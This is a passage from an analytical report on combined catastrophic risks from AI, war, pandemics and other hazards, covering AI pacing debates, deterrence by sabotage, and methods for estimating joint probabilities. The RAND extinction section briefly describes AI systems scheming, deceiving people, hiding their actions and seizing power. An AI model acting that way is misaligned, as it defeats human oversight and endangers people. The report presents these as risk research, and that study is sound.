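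The September ruling is the latest on the substance of the case. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

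This dispute began months before the war with Iran, but the war affected how the appeals court handled it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". In peacetime, Anthropic might have had a better chance of keeping its contracts while the judges decided.

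The Pentagon has a strong argument that a private company should not decide how a country fights, since the company has no democratic mandate and its limits could fail at a bad moment. But changing the supplier or the contract does not make a model more reliable. If developers can no longer insist on limits, the military's own testing has to catch the failures they were worried about, and commanders have the least time for testing in wartime. The case shows pressure to remove a safeguard, but not that the Pentagon had put an untested autonomous weapon into use.

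### Why rivals find it hard to slow down

Companies that want more time for safety work fear falling behind competitors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

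Amodei has given the same reason for rejecting a complete pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The second essay, published on 30 November, also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company may extend it beyond January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the time would go mainly into protecting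 the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and improving its alignment with human intentions. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay also reduced Anthropic's lead by far less than six weeks. Its main benefit would come from better security and alignment, which the estimate does not measure.

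Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that waiting 14 days each time would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and waiting 60 days would delay it by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. A delay of 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

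Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Research would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed. Amodei also supports talks with China, but would not pause research first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. A leading country might manage alone if it takes months, but if it takes many years, no country's lead is long enough and an agreement is essential.

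War would make any international agreement on AI harder to reach and to keep. The nuclear treaty New START let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's bases. The two governments suspended the visits in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia then invaded Ukraine, talks on restarting the inspections broke down, and the treaty has since expired without the inspections resuming. An AI agreement would probably be more fragile, because warheads and missiles are easier to count than advances in software.

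### When a disaster removes the overseers

The New START inspections first stopped because the pandemic kept inspectors at home, not because of a dispute. In the same month, the US Food and Drug Administration postponed most of its inspections of foreign drug factories, even though many of those factories kept operating.

COVID-19 also left fewer people checking AI. In March 2020 YouTube had fewer reviewers able to work, so it let software take down more videos without human review. YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice the usual number. Users appealed about 320,000 of those removals, and YouTube restored around half of the appealed videos. By September it was returning more of the work to people.

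This case meets the test for interaction between risks because the software also made mistakes before the pandemic, but reviewers caught more of them. The harm was modest, and YouTube knowingly chose to remove too much instead of too little. A laboratory that lost its safety testers halfway through an evaluation would face a harder choice, because it might not learn of a dangerous fault until after releasing the model.

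Gaps in oversight also matter more as development speeds up. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, as much progress happens during a three-month gap in oversight as during a six-month gap the year before.

A disaster could slow AI development too. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would hold back every leading developer. The effect on AI risk would depend on whether development or oversight recovered faster. Developers have large revenues and can do much of their work remotely, while government evaluators depend on budgets that would also have to pay for hospitals, soldiers or flood defences.

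### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals can't agree to slow down, they may try to stop one another by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could use the threat of force to restrain an AI race. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

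Their argument runs as follows:

1. The first state to control a superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over nuclear-armed rivals. If it lost control of the system instead, everybody would be in danger.
2. Rivals would therefore see an all-out attempt to build one as a threat to their survival, whether or not it succeeded.
3. They have ways to stop it. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.
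4. Each state knows that its own project is vulnerable, so it has reason not to make the attempt.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and they propose ways to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how their responses would escalate. They would build large data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also be more open about what their data centres are doing, possibly with AI-assisted inspections, to reduce the chance that someone attacks a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that countries keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and build up their own chip industries.

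Sabotaging a rival's AI project differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state with second-strike capability can wait until after an attack to retaliate, but sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes the project. A worried government therefore has a reason to act early and on weak evidence.

Critics say the evidence will usually be weak. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments would struggle to observe the progress they are meant to deter. Satellites can photograph data centres and power lines but cannot detect a better algorithm. A spy agency might miss a dangerous project or mistake an ordinary one for a bid for dominance. Inspections would help, but a government that believed its security depended on its AI might refuse them.

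The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise early enough to act on, and that "superintelligence" does not provide one. Self-improvement is also hard to use as a threshold because it covers a broad spectrum of work, as Amodei describes in a passage that Lifland quotes. The spectrum runs from AI writing code to filter training data, which it has long done at AI companies, to AI building its successor without any human involvement. A government that drew the line near the start of that spectrum would have to sabotage almost every large developer, while one that waited for the far end might act too late.

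The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to nuclear war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned in 2025 that a strike by one great power on another's data centres could escalate. Two past attacks on nuclear programmes at best delayed them, and neither target had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them.

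A simple calculation shows how fear of AI could make that danger look acceptable. Suppose a leader thinks a rival's project has a probability *p* of causing a disaster as bad as nuclear war, that sabotage would stop it with probability *s*, and that sabotage would start a nuclear war with probability *e*. Sabotage lowers the total risk only if

*e* < *ps* / (1 − *p*(1 − *s*))

If *p* is 10% and *s* is 50%, a leader would accept up to about a 5% chance of nuclear war. Raising *p* to 50% raises the limit to about 33%. A leader who overestimated the danger from the rival's AI could therefore accept a very high risk of nuclear war and believe it was the cautious choice.

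The estimate of Anthropic's training delay suggests that *s* may be low for mild forms of sabotage. If postponing a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, secretly spoiling one run might not delay them much longer. An attacker who needed a long delay would have to destroy chips or stop the research, and these are the attacks most likely to start a war.

Supporters can reply that the threat might deter even if carrying it out would be unwise, as with nuclear weapons, and that an unrestrained race has its own dangers. These are reasonable arguments for telling rivals where the limits are. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a White House plan for an incident hotline with China, which could help a government explain a suspicious failure before its rival retaliated. A hotline would be useful even without the rest of the deterrence proposal.

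### Whether delay lowers the total risk

Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to make AI safe. But if a safe superintelligence could prevent nuclear war, pandemics and climate disasters, waiting for it would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. McAleese uses a simple model to compare the two effects.

The model separates state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, such as the risk of nuclear war while countries keep large arsenals. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. McAleese assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. A safe superintelligence would then remove the other risks.

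Most of the other figures come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord estimates the existential risk per century at 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and at 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural hazards together. The total is about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by around 300 times as much as it raises state risk.

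New technologies are a larger danger. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30. The model adds 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks, for a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that delaying AI helps if these other risks are low or falling, but that speeding it up might help if they are rising or higher than the risk from AI.

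That conclusion compares totals for the century, whereas a decision about delay depends on how much each risk changes in a year. Spread evenly, the 8% adds only about 0.09% a year. If *a* is the current risk from AI, *g* its yearly fall and *h* the yearly risk from everything else, waiting another year lowers the total risk when

*h* < *g* / (1 − *a* + *g*)

With McAleese's starting values, waiting would make things worse only if the other risks exceeded about 2% a year. The table applies the same reasoning to a ten-year delay. Building superintelligence immediately would carry a 50% risk in every case.

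| Assumptions during a ten-year delay | Total existential risk |
|---|---|
| AI risk falls 1 point a year, state risks only | 40.0% |
| The same, plus the 8% from new technologies spread over a century | 40.5% |
| The same, but the whole 8% falls within the ten years | 45.1% |
| AI risk does not fall, the 8% spread over a century | 50.5% |
| AI risk falls 0.1 points a year, the whole 8% within the ten years | 53.3% |

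The answer therefore depends mainly on how fast safety research lowers the risk from AI. If the other risks are spread over the century, delay is worthwhile at the start as long as AI risk falls by at least about 0.05 percentage points a year, a twentieth of McAleese's rate. But that rate is a guess, which McAleese calls very uncertain, and steady progress at that rate would solve the problem in about 50 years. Chips also get cheaper during a delay, so more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some without safety teams. If that happened, the risk from AI might not fall at all.

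The model will be less useful to people who reject its starting assumptions. The Federation of American Scientists describes a view of AI as a powerful but "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. Someone who holds this view would start far below 50% and would not expect AI to abolish war and disease, so they would expect delay to do less good and less harm.

### If AI raises the other risks during the delay

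In the model, the other risks are separate from AI, but AI may raise them long before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the biosecurity survey, experts thought that one AI capability would raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic fivefold. If AI multiplied all the other existential risks by five, the total risk after a ten-year delay would be 42.7% instead of 40.5%. The increase would have to be twentyfold to cancel the benefit of waiting. Some of Ord's figures may already include AI's effect on these risks, so multiplying them may count part of that effect twice.

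In this model, war matters more through its effect on AI than through its direct chance of ending humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that a war between great powers has a 1% chance of starting each year and would raise the risk from AI by ten percentage points by ending cooperation on safety. That would add an average of 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, about 100 times the model's direct existential risk from nuclear war, and cancel a tenth of the benefit of each year's delay. A delay could also add dangers that the model leaves out, such as termination shock if governments came to depend on cooling the climate.

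The effect of a slowdown also depends on what it covers. If companies stopped training new models but everyone could still use the existing ones, attackers would keep the help they already had and could learn to use it better. If the slowdown also covered AI tools that make biological or cyber attacks easier, the other risks might fall during the delay, which would strengthen the case for slowing down. McAleese favours this broader approach of holding back the most dangerous technologies of every kind while speeding up protective ones. It would need more cooperation between governments than a pause in AI training alone, so it would be easier to arrange before a war or a pandemic than during one.

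## Estimating the risk of combined catastrophes

McAleese's model of delay gives each risk its own number. Estimating a joint scenario also requires a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened, and analysts usually have the least evidence for this number.

### Two hazards in the same year

Suppose one hazard occurs in 1% of years and another in 2% (these numbers are invented). If they are independent, both occur in 0.02% of years, or once in 5,000 years. If the first raises the probability of the second to 20%, both occur in 0.2% of years, ten times as often.

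This link doesn't by itself make the world more dangerous. If the second hazard still occurs in 2% of years overall, the link only moves some of those occurrences into years when the first hazard also occurs. More disasters then share a year, so the chance of at least one disaster in a year falls from 2.98% to 2.8%.

The link raises expected harm in two cases. In the first, the two disasters do more damage together than they would separately, for instance because the first has filled the hospitals. In the second, the link adds new events. The second hazard keeps its 2% chance in years without the first but strikes more often after it, so it occurs in 2.18% of years overall. The table assumes that each disaster alone kills 10 million people.

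| Invented case | Both in a year | At least one in a year | Expected deaths a year if both together kill 20 million | Expected deaths a year if both together kill 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hazards | 0.02% | 2.98% | 300,000 | 306,000 |
| Linked, second hazard still at 2% overall | 0.2% | 2.8% | 300,000 | 360,000 |
| Linked, with new events | 0.2% | 2.98% | 318,000 | 378,000 |

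*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns against using losses from isolated scenarios unchanged in a connected system. It also separates the probability of a catastrophe from the expected loss. The two can move in opposite directions. From the first row of the table to the second, the chance of at least one disaster falls while the expected deaths in the last column rise by more than a sixth.

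Independent hazards can also combine if recovery is slow. If the world needed ten years to recover from the first disaster, the second would have an 18% chance of striking during that time.

The effect of a shared cause can also be large. Suppose relations between great powers are tense in one year out of ten. In tense years the first hazard has a 5.5% chance of occurring and the second 11%, and in calm years the chances are 0.5% and 1%. The averages are still 1% and 2%, but both hazards occur in 0.065% of years, more than three times the rate if they were independent. Someone who saw only the record of when each hazard occurred might conclude that the first causes the second and spend money on breaking a link that doesn't exist.

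### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The formula that the Federation of American Scientists applies to AI is common in national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. Under the formula, a government can lower risk by reducing any of the three. Polio vaccination, for example, made people less vulnerable and gave the virus fewer chances to spread, so the risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists.

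In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) criticized methods that the US Department of Homeland Security used to decide which sites to protect from terrorists. He objected that the formula ignores correlations among its three parts. He also found that the resulting risk scores don't add up properly across targets and can't show how best to divide a budget, and that the numbers used for the three parts are subjective and ambiguous.

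An invented example shows why correlation matters. In half of all years, an epidemic strains hospital network X. In those years, X has a 10% chance of a cyberattack, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time because the staff are overstretched. In other years, the chance of an attack is 2%, and an attack succeeds 10% of the time. On average, X has a 6% chance of an attack and an attack has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying the averages gives a 3% chance of a successful attack. Network Y has a steady 7% chance of an attack and the same 50% chance of success, which gives 3.5%. If a successful attack does equal damage to either network, the formula ranks Y as the greater risk. But the true chance of a successful attack on X is 4.6%, because attacks on X come mostly when it is weakest.

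*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) states that omitted correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. This is a central problem for combined catastrophes, because in these scenarios a single event often raises both the threat and the vulnerability.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) similarly concludes that when the formula's three parts depend on one another, analysts have to estimate their joint probability and can't simply multiply them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts much of this, citing Cox and calling the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation. The formula can still serve as a list of places to intervene, but multiplying three guesses is not a sound way to rank an AI-assisted epidemic against a cyberattack on missile warning.

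### Opponents who react to the estimate

Unlike an earthquake, an attacker might respond to a risk assessment. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns the ranking and chooses the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender has prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The two attacks that the defender rated most likely therefore have no chance of happening.

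Keeping the ranking secret doesn't fully solve this. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. Without any defence, either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting the toll of either to 200,000. Because B seems the better choice for the attacker, a conventional analysis spends the whole budget on protecting against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't, protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

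Attackers can choose when to strike as well as what to target. If they wait for an epidemic before launching a cyberattack, multiplying the yearly chances of the two events would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening together. According to the National Research Council, analysts tend to overstate how much a defence helps if they ignore an attacker's ability to switch targets, and to understate it if they ignore deterrence.

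Specialists disagree about the remedy. Some would extend ordinary probability methods to cover deliberate choices, while others would replace them with game theory, in which each side chooses its best reply to the other. Cox favours models in which the defender chooses a defence after predicting the attacker's best response to each option. These models need an assumption about what the attacker wants. This is hard to judge for a terrorist group, and would be harder for an AI system outside human control because it would have no track record.

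### Counting one pathway twice

If somebody uses AI to help cause an epidemic, it could count as an AI catastrophe or a biological one, and an analyst who adds separate estimates for the two may count it twice. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 10% and that of a biological catastrophe is 3%, and that both figures include the same 1% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic. Adding them gives 13%, but if there is no other overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 12%.

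The usual correction is to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The formula gives the correct total but counts two different kinds of event as "A and B". An AI-assisted epidemic is a single disaster that fits both categories, while a nuclear war followed by the reckless release of an untested AI is two disasters, and the first may make the second worse. It is therefore safer to make separate estimates for biological catastrophes without AI, AI catastrophes without a pathogen, and catastrophes that involve both, and then add them.

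Double counting is an easy mistake to make with real assessments. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND, lists as the first consequence of AI that it amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The study also has a separate chapter on each of those three, and the chapter on pandemics includes engineered pathogens. It gives no total, so it doesn't count anything twice, but a reader who added up the risks from each hazard would count some of the risk twice.

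Adding the probabilities of two outcomes gives the probability that either happens, provided they cannot both happen. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this assumption when it adds the probability of human extinction to that of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as an industrial revolution). Anyone using the method for a different question would need to check the assumption, since AI might arrive first and then cause extinction.

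Separate estimates may describe different kinds of event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people in the AI industry who quote a "p(doom)", their personal guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, define doom differently. Some mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation. Adding one person's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to another's estimate of the chance of a nuclear war that kills millions would give a number with no clear meaning.

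### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the biosecurity survey, tried to collect comparable estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) estimated the chances of disasters by 2100, first alone and then in teams. The institute rewarded both persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts.

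The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The results also show how hard it is to build a total from separate estimates. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, and the median nuclear expert put the chance of a nuclear one at 8%. These add up to the whole 20%, leaving nothing for pandemics. Different experts answered each question, and medians of the parts don't generally sum to the median of the total, so this doesn't prove that anyone counted a pathway twice. But nobody can work out from the published medians how much overlap the participants had in mind.

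*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* also notes that experts' views of different catastrophic risks were strongly correlated in the tournament, so those who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about others. This correlation between opinions may reflect temperament or general pessimism, and it is not evidence about whether a nuclear war makes an AI disaster more likely.

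The tournament's AI forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The participants were picturing much slower progress, but this doesn't show that their forecasts of catastrophe were too low, because faster progress could also bring better defences.

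### RAND's assessment of six hazards

Willis and colleagues carried out their assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, after Congress required one by law. They reviewed published research on AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They named interactions among the hazards as one of four factors behind the change, along with the pace of technology, the state of global governance and failures of human development.

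Estimates of catastrophic risks vary enormously in quality. The geological record suggests that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Willis and colleagues give no figure for AI and call the likelihood of catastrophe "deeply uncertain", with little data or rigorous modelling on which to base an estimate.

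The researchers did not centre the study on probabilities because evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and they doubted that formally questioning experts would help much with very new or poorly understood ones. They also thought that ranking such different processes by one number would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what effects it would have, how people could respond and how good the evidence was. This approach separates the well-understood parts of a causal chain from the rest, which a single probability can't do.

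However, the chapters on individual hazards concentrate on direct effects. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that indirect effects also deserve attention, and these include most of the ways one disaster affects defences against another. They also report low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe leads to the collapse of civilisation, and caution that this does not mean the probability is low. A joint estimate built from their chapters would therefore be least reliable on how the hazards interact.

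### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 another RAND team published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They asked whether an AI could kill everybody if it tried, not whether it would try.

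They examined three scenarios, and reached a different verdict on each:

- Nuclear war: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even the use of all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors.
- Engineered pathogens: the team couldn't say that this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves.
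- Malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberately overheating the planet: the team judged this a true extinction threat, and so a possible refutation of the hypothesis. But it was unclear what AI would contribute, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

The team concluded that none of the three could cause extinction by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need four things: the goal of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Evaluators can look for signs of each. Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to build more autonomous AI and have observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. The team nonetheless opposed shutting down AI development,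 because people would lose benefits they value to avoid a very uncertain danger. They recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, improving pandemic surveillance and funding AI safety research.

Critics objected that extinction was the wrong threshold. An AI seeking power would not have to kill everybody to get it. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand people, and most of the Dutch forces surrendered the next day. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take its time over anything else. The critics also saw no reason why an advanced AI would use only the three methods the researchers had chosen.

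These are good objections to reading the study as a verdict on AI risk in general, but they don't refute its narrower result about direct extinction. The choice of hypothesis is harder to defend, because the word "conclusively" made it hard to disprove. The study couldn't rule out one scenario and found that another was a real threat with an unclear role for AI, yet neither result counted as a clear refutation. A hypothesis that AI could not raise the chance of extinction would have been much easier to disprove.

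The RAND report mostly analysed the scenarios one at a time, which is its more important limitation for estimating combined risks. Each catastrophe alone could fall short of extinction, yet the survivors of one might not withstand the next. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together", and that a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to later natural disasters. These points weaken its reassuring finding on nuclear war, which depends on survivors being able to recover. But the report did not analyse combinations as a separate scenario, so its findings set no upper limit on the joint risk.

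### Ways of modelling the links

RAND's two studies describe the links between hazards mostly in words. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) presents two mathematical tools for modeling them. One is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an event, such as "the safeguards fail", and each arrow carries a conditional probability. Analysts can change one node and see how the probability of the final outcome changes. They must also state which events they think influence which others, so other people can challenge a particular arrow.

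A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Analysts can estimate each hazard separately, then choose a copula to describe how strongly the hazards are linked. If one hazard has a 1% chance of striking each year and another has a 2% chance, the chance that both strike in the same year could be anything from zero to 1%, depending on the copula. The separate figures give no reason to prefer any value in that range. Before 2008, banks used a simple copula to price bundles of mortgages and badly underestimated how many loans would fail together in a slump, even though they had far more data on mortgages than anyone has on catastrophes.

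Many studies of AI risk leave out the links between risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses each risk independently, though it notes that real risks are much more entangled. It gives the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to hack another country's autonomous weapons. A list of separate risks would split this scenario across three or four entries.

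A systems view of global risk starts from the links between hazards. On this view, much of the danger comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that the global system produces, so a list of outside shocks misses part of it. The same trade routes that make food cheap can spread disease and leave cities dependent on distant harvests. Such a system's behaviour can't be predicted purely from its parts, so adding up hazards will give the wrong answer even if each estimate is right. This view suggests where to look for joint risks, but its weakness is that it doesn't show how large they are.

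UNDRR's *Hazards with escalation potential*, a report from the UN's disaster risk office and several partners, drew on existing research, a survey of experts and consultations. It found that the hazards most likely to escalate can affect several systems at once and get past established responses. Planners can usefully screen hazards for these two traits without claiming more precision than the evidence supports.

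### Interaction coefficients without data

It is tempting to sum up each link in one number. An interaction coefficient *k* could say how many times more often two hazards coincide than they would by chance:

P(both) = *k* × P(first) × P(second)

In the opening example *k* is 10, but we could hardly ever measure such a number from the historical record. If the two hazards were independent, the chance of a century with no year in which both struck would be 98%. If *k* were 10, it would still be 82%. A century without a double disaster is therefore almost no evidence about which is right. Ruling out a *k* of 10 with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 years without a double disaster. The hazards would have to stay the same throughout, and AI has changed greatly in only five years.

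The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of hazards. RAND's six hazards form 15 pairs, 20 groups of three and 57 combinations of two or more in all. An expert who had to give a coefficient for each combination would mostly be guessing, and a computer model would then combine the guesses into a total with more decimal places than they justify.

The joint probability of two catastrophes is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, so errors in the two estimates also multiply. If each estimate might be ten times too high or too low, the result might be a hundred times too high or too low, a range wide enough to support almost any policy.

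There is also the chance that the whole calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. They test the idea on calculations of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could cause a catastrophe. The full probability is

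P(event) = P(event if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If the two invented hazards are independent, the probability of both is 0.02%. If there is a 10% chance that the argument for independence is wrong, and *k* would then be 10, the probability nearly doubles, to 0.038%. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, and doubt about it matters most when the calculated probability is very small, as it usually is for joint catastrophes.

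Expert judgement can't easily fill the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that analysts may have to rely on it for rare and severe AI risks, but that its proper use and limits are underexplored. Brown and Cox, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, say that experts' probabilities for what political leaders and combatants will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Later tournaments have shown that good forecasters can beat chance on questions that resolve within a year or so, but nobody has shown the same for events decades away, let alone for pairs of them.

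### Data that would help

Data are also lacking for combined catastrophes that don't involve AI. The National Research Council describes a possible earthquake in the river delta east of San Francisco, where fragile levees protect farmland below sea level. A strong earthquake could breach many kilometres of levees and let in salt water. The aqueduct that carries 60% of the Los Angeles region's fresh water might then have to shut, possibly for nine months. Scientists know a good deal about the earthquakes and the levees, but the full cascade has never happened, so they have no record from which to estimate its probability.

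The council also quotes JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. JASON concluded in 2009 that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have never occurred, and that reliable work has to address smaller, testable parts of the problem. For joint risks, the testable part is usually the link between one risk and another. For example, engineers can measure how often two warning programs make the same mistake without knowing the chance of a nuclear war.

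Researchers could also study smaller events that coincide, such as hospital outages and local epidemics, which are both common enough to count. If health agencies recorded the dates and deaths for both, researchers could compare weeks with neither, only an outage, only an epidemic, and both. This would show whether the two together do more harm than the sum of what each does alone. The result would be better than a guess, though it might not apply to a global pandemic.

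Exercises could use the same four-way design. In an invented example, 10% of teams in a simulated crisis escalate with neither factor present, 20% with an AI adviser, and 15% with an unexplained outbreak. If the effects added up, 25% would escalate with both. If 40% did, the extra 15 percentage points would be the interaction. Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many teams as measuring an equally large effect of the adviser alone. This makes such experiments expensive, which may be one reason why most war games have tested a single factor.

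Forecasters could help by answering conditional questions, as those in the biosecurity survey did, and then checking that their answers are consistent. For example, a forecaster might give the first hazard a 1% chance, and the second a 20% chance if the first occurs and a 2% chance otherwise. Together, these answers imply a 2.18% overall chance of the second hazard. If the forecaster had separately put that overall chance at 2%, at least one answer would need to change. Answers that pass this check may still be wrong.

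Officials can make some decisions without a precise coefficient. Suppose a backup system costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $3 trillion of extra damage in any year when both invented hazards strike. It would pay for itself if both struck in more than about 0.033% of years, which requires *k* to be above 1.7. Officials would only have to judge whether *k* exceeds that threshold, and tests of the link between the hazards might settle that long before anyone could say whether *k* is 5 or 50.

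## Whether institutions built for single risks miss the interactions

Officials can weigh the cost of a backup system against the chance of a double disaster only if someone is responsible for making that comparison. Most bodies that manage catastrophic risks deal with one hazard each. *AI Convergence*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that policy experts have traditionally examined each technology in isolation and assumed that the threats interact little. Laws and treaties give this claim only mixed support, since several already cover links between hazards. Exercises and inquiries are more worrying, because they show information and responsibility getting lost between organisations even when there is only one disaster.

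### Who is responsible for what

An institution needs to consider another hazard only if that hazard could disable the institution's own safeguards, or if the institution holds information that someone else would need. For example, a nuclear command has to consider an epidemic among its crews, but nuclear inspectors can safely ignore drought forecasts.

| Institution | Status | Whether it must consider other risks |
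|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force, but the 2026 review ended without consensus | No. Inspectors check nuclear material, not command systems |
| National nuclear commands | Operating, with few international rules on their use of AI | AI in part, through national policy and pledges of human control |
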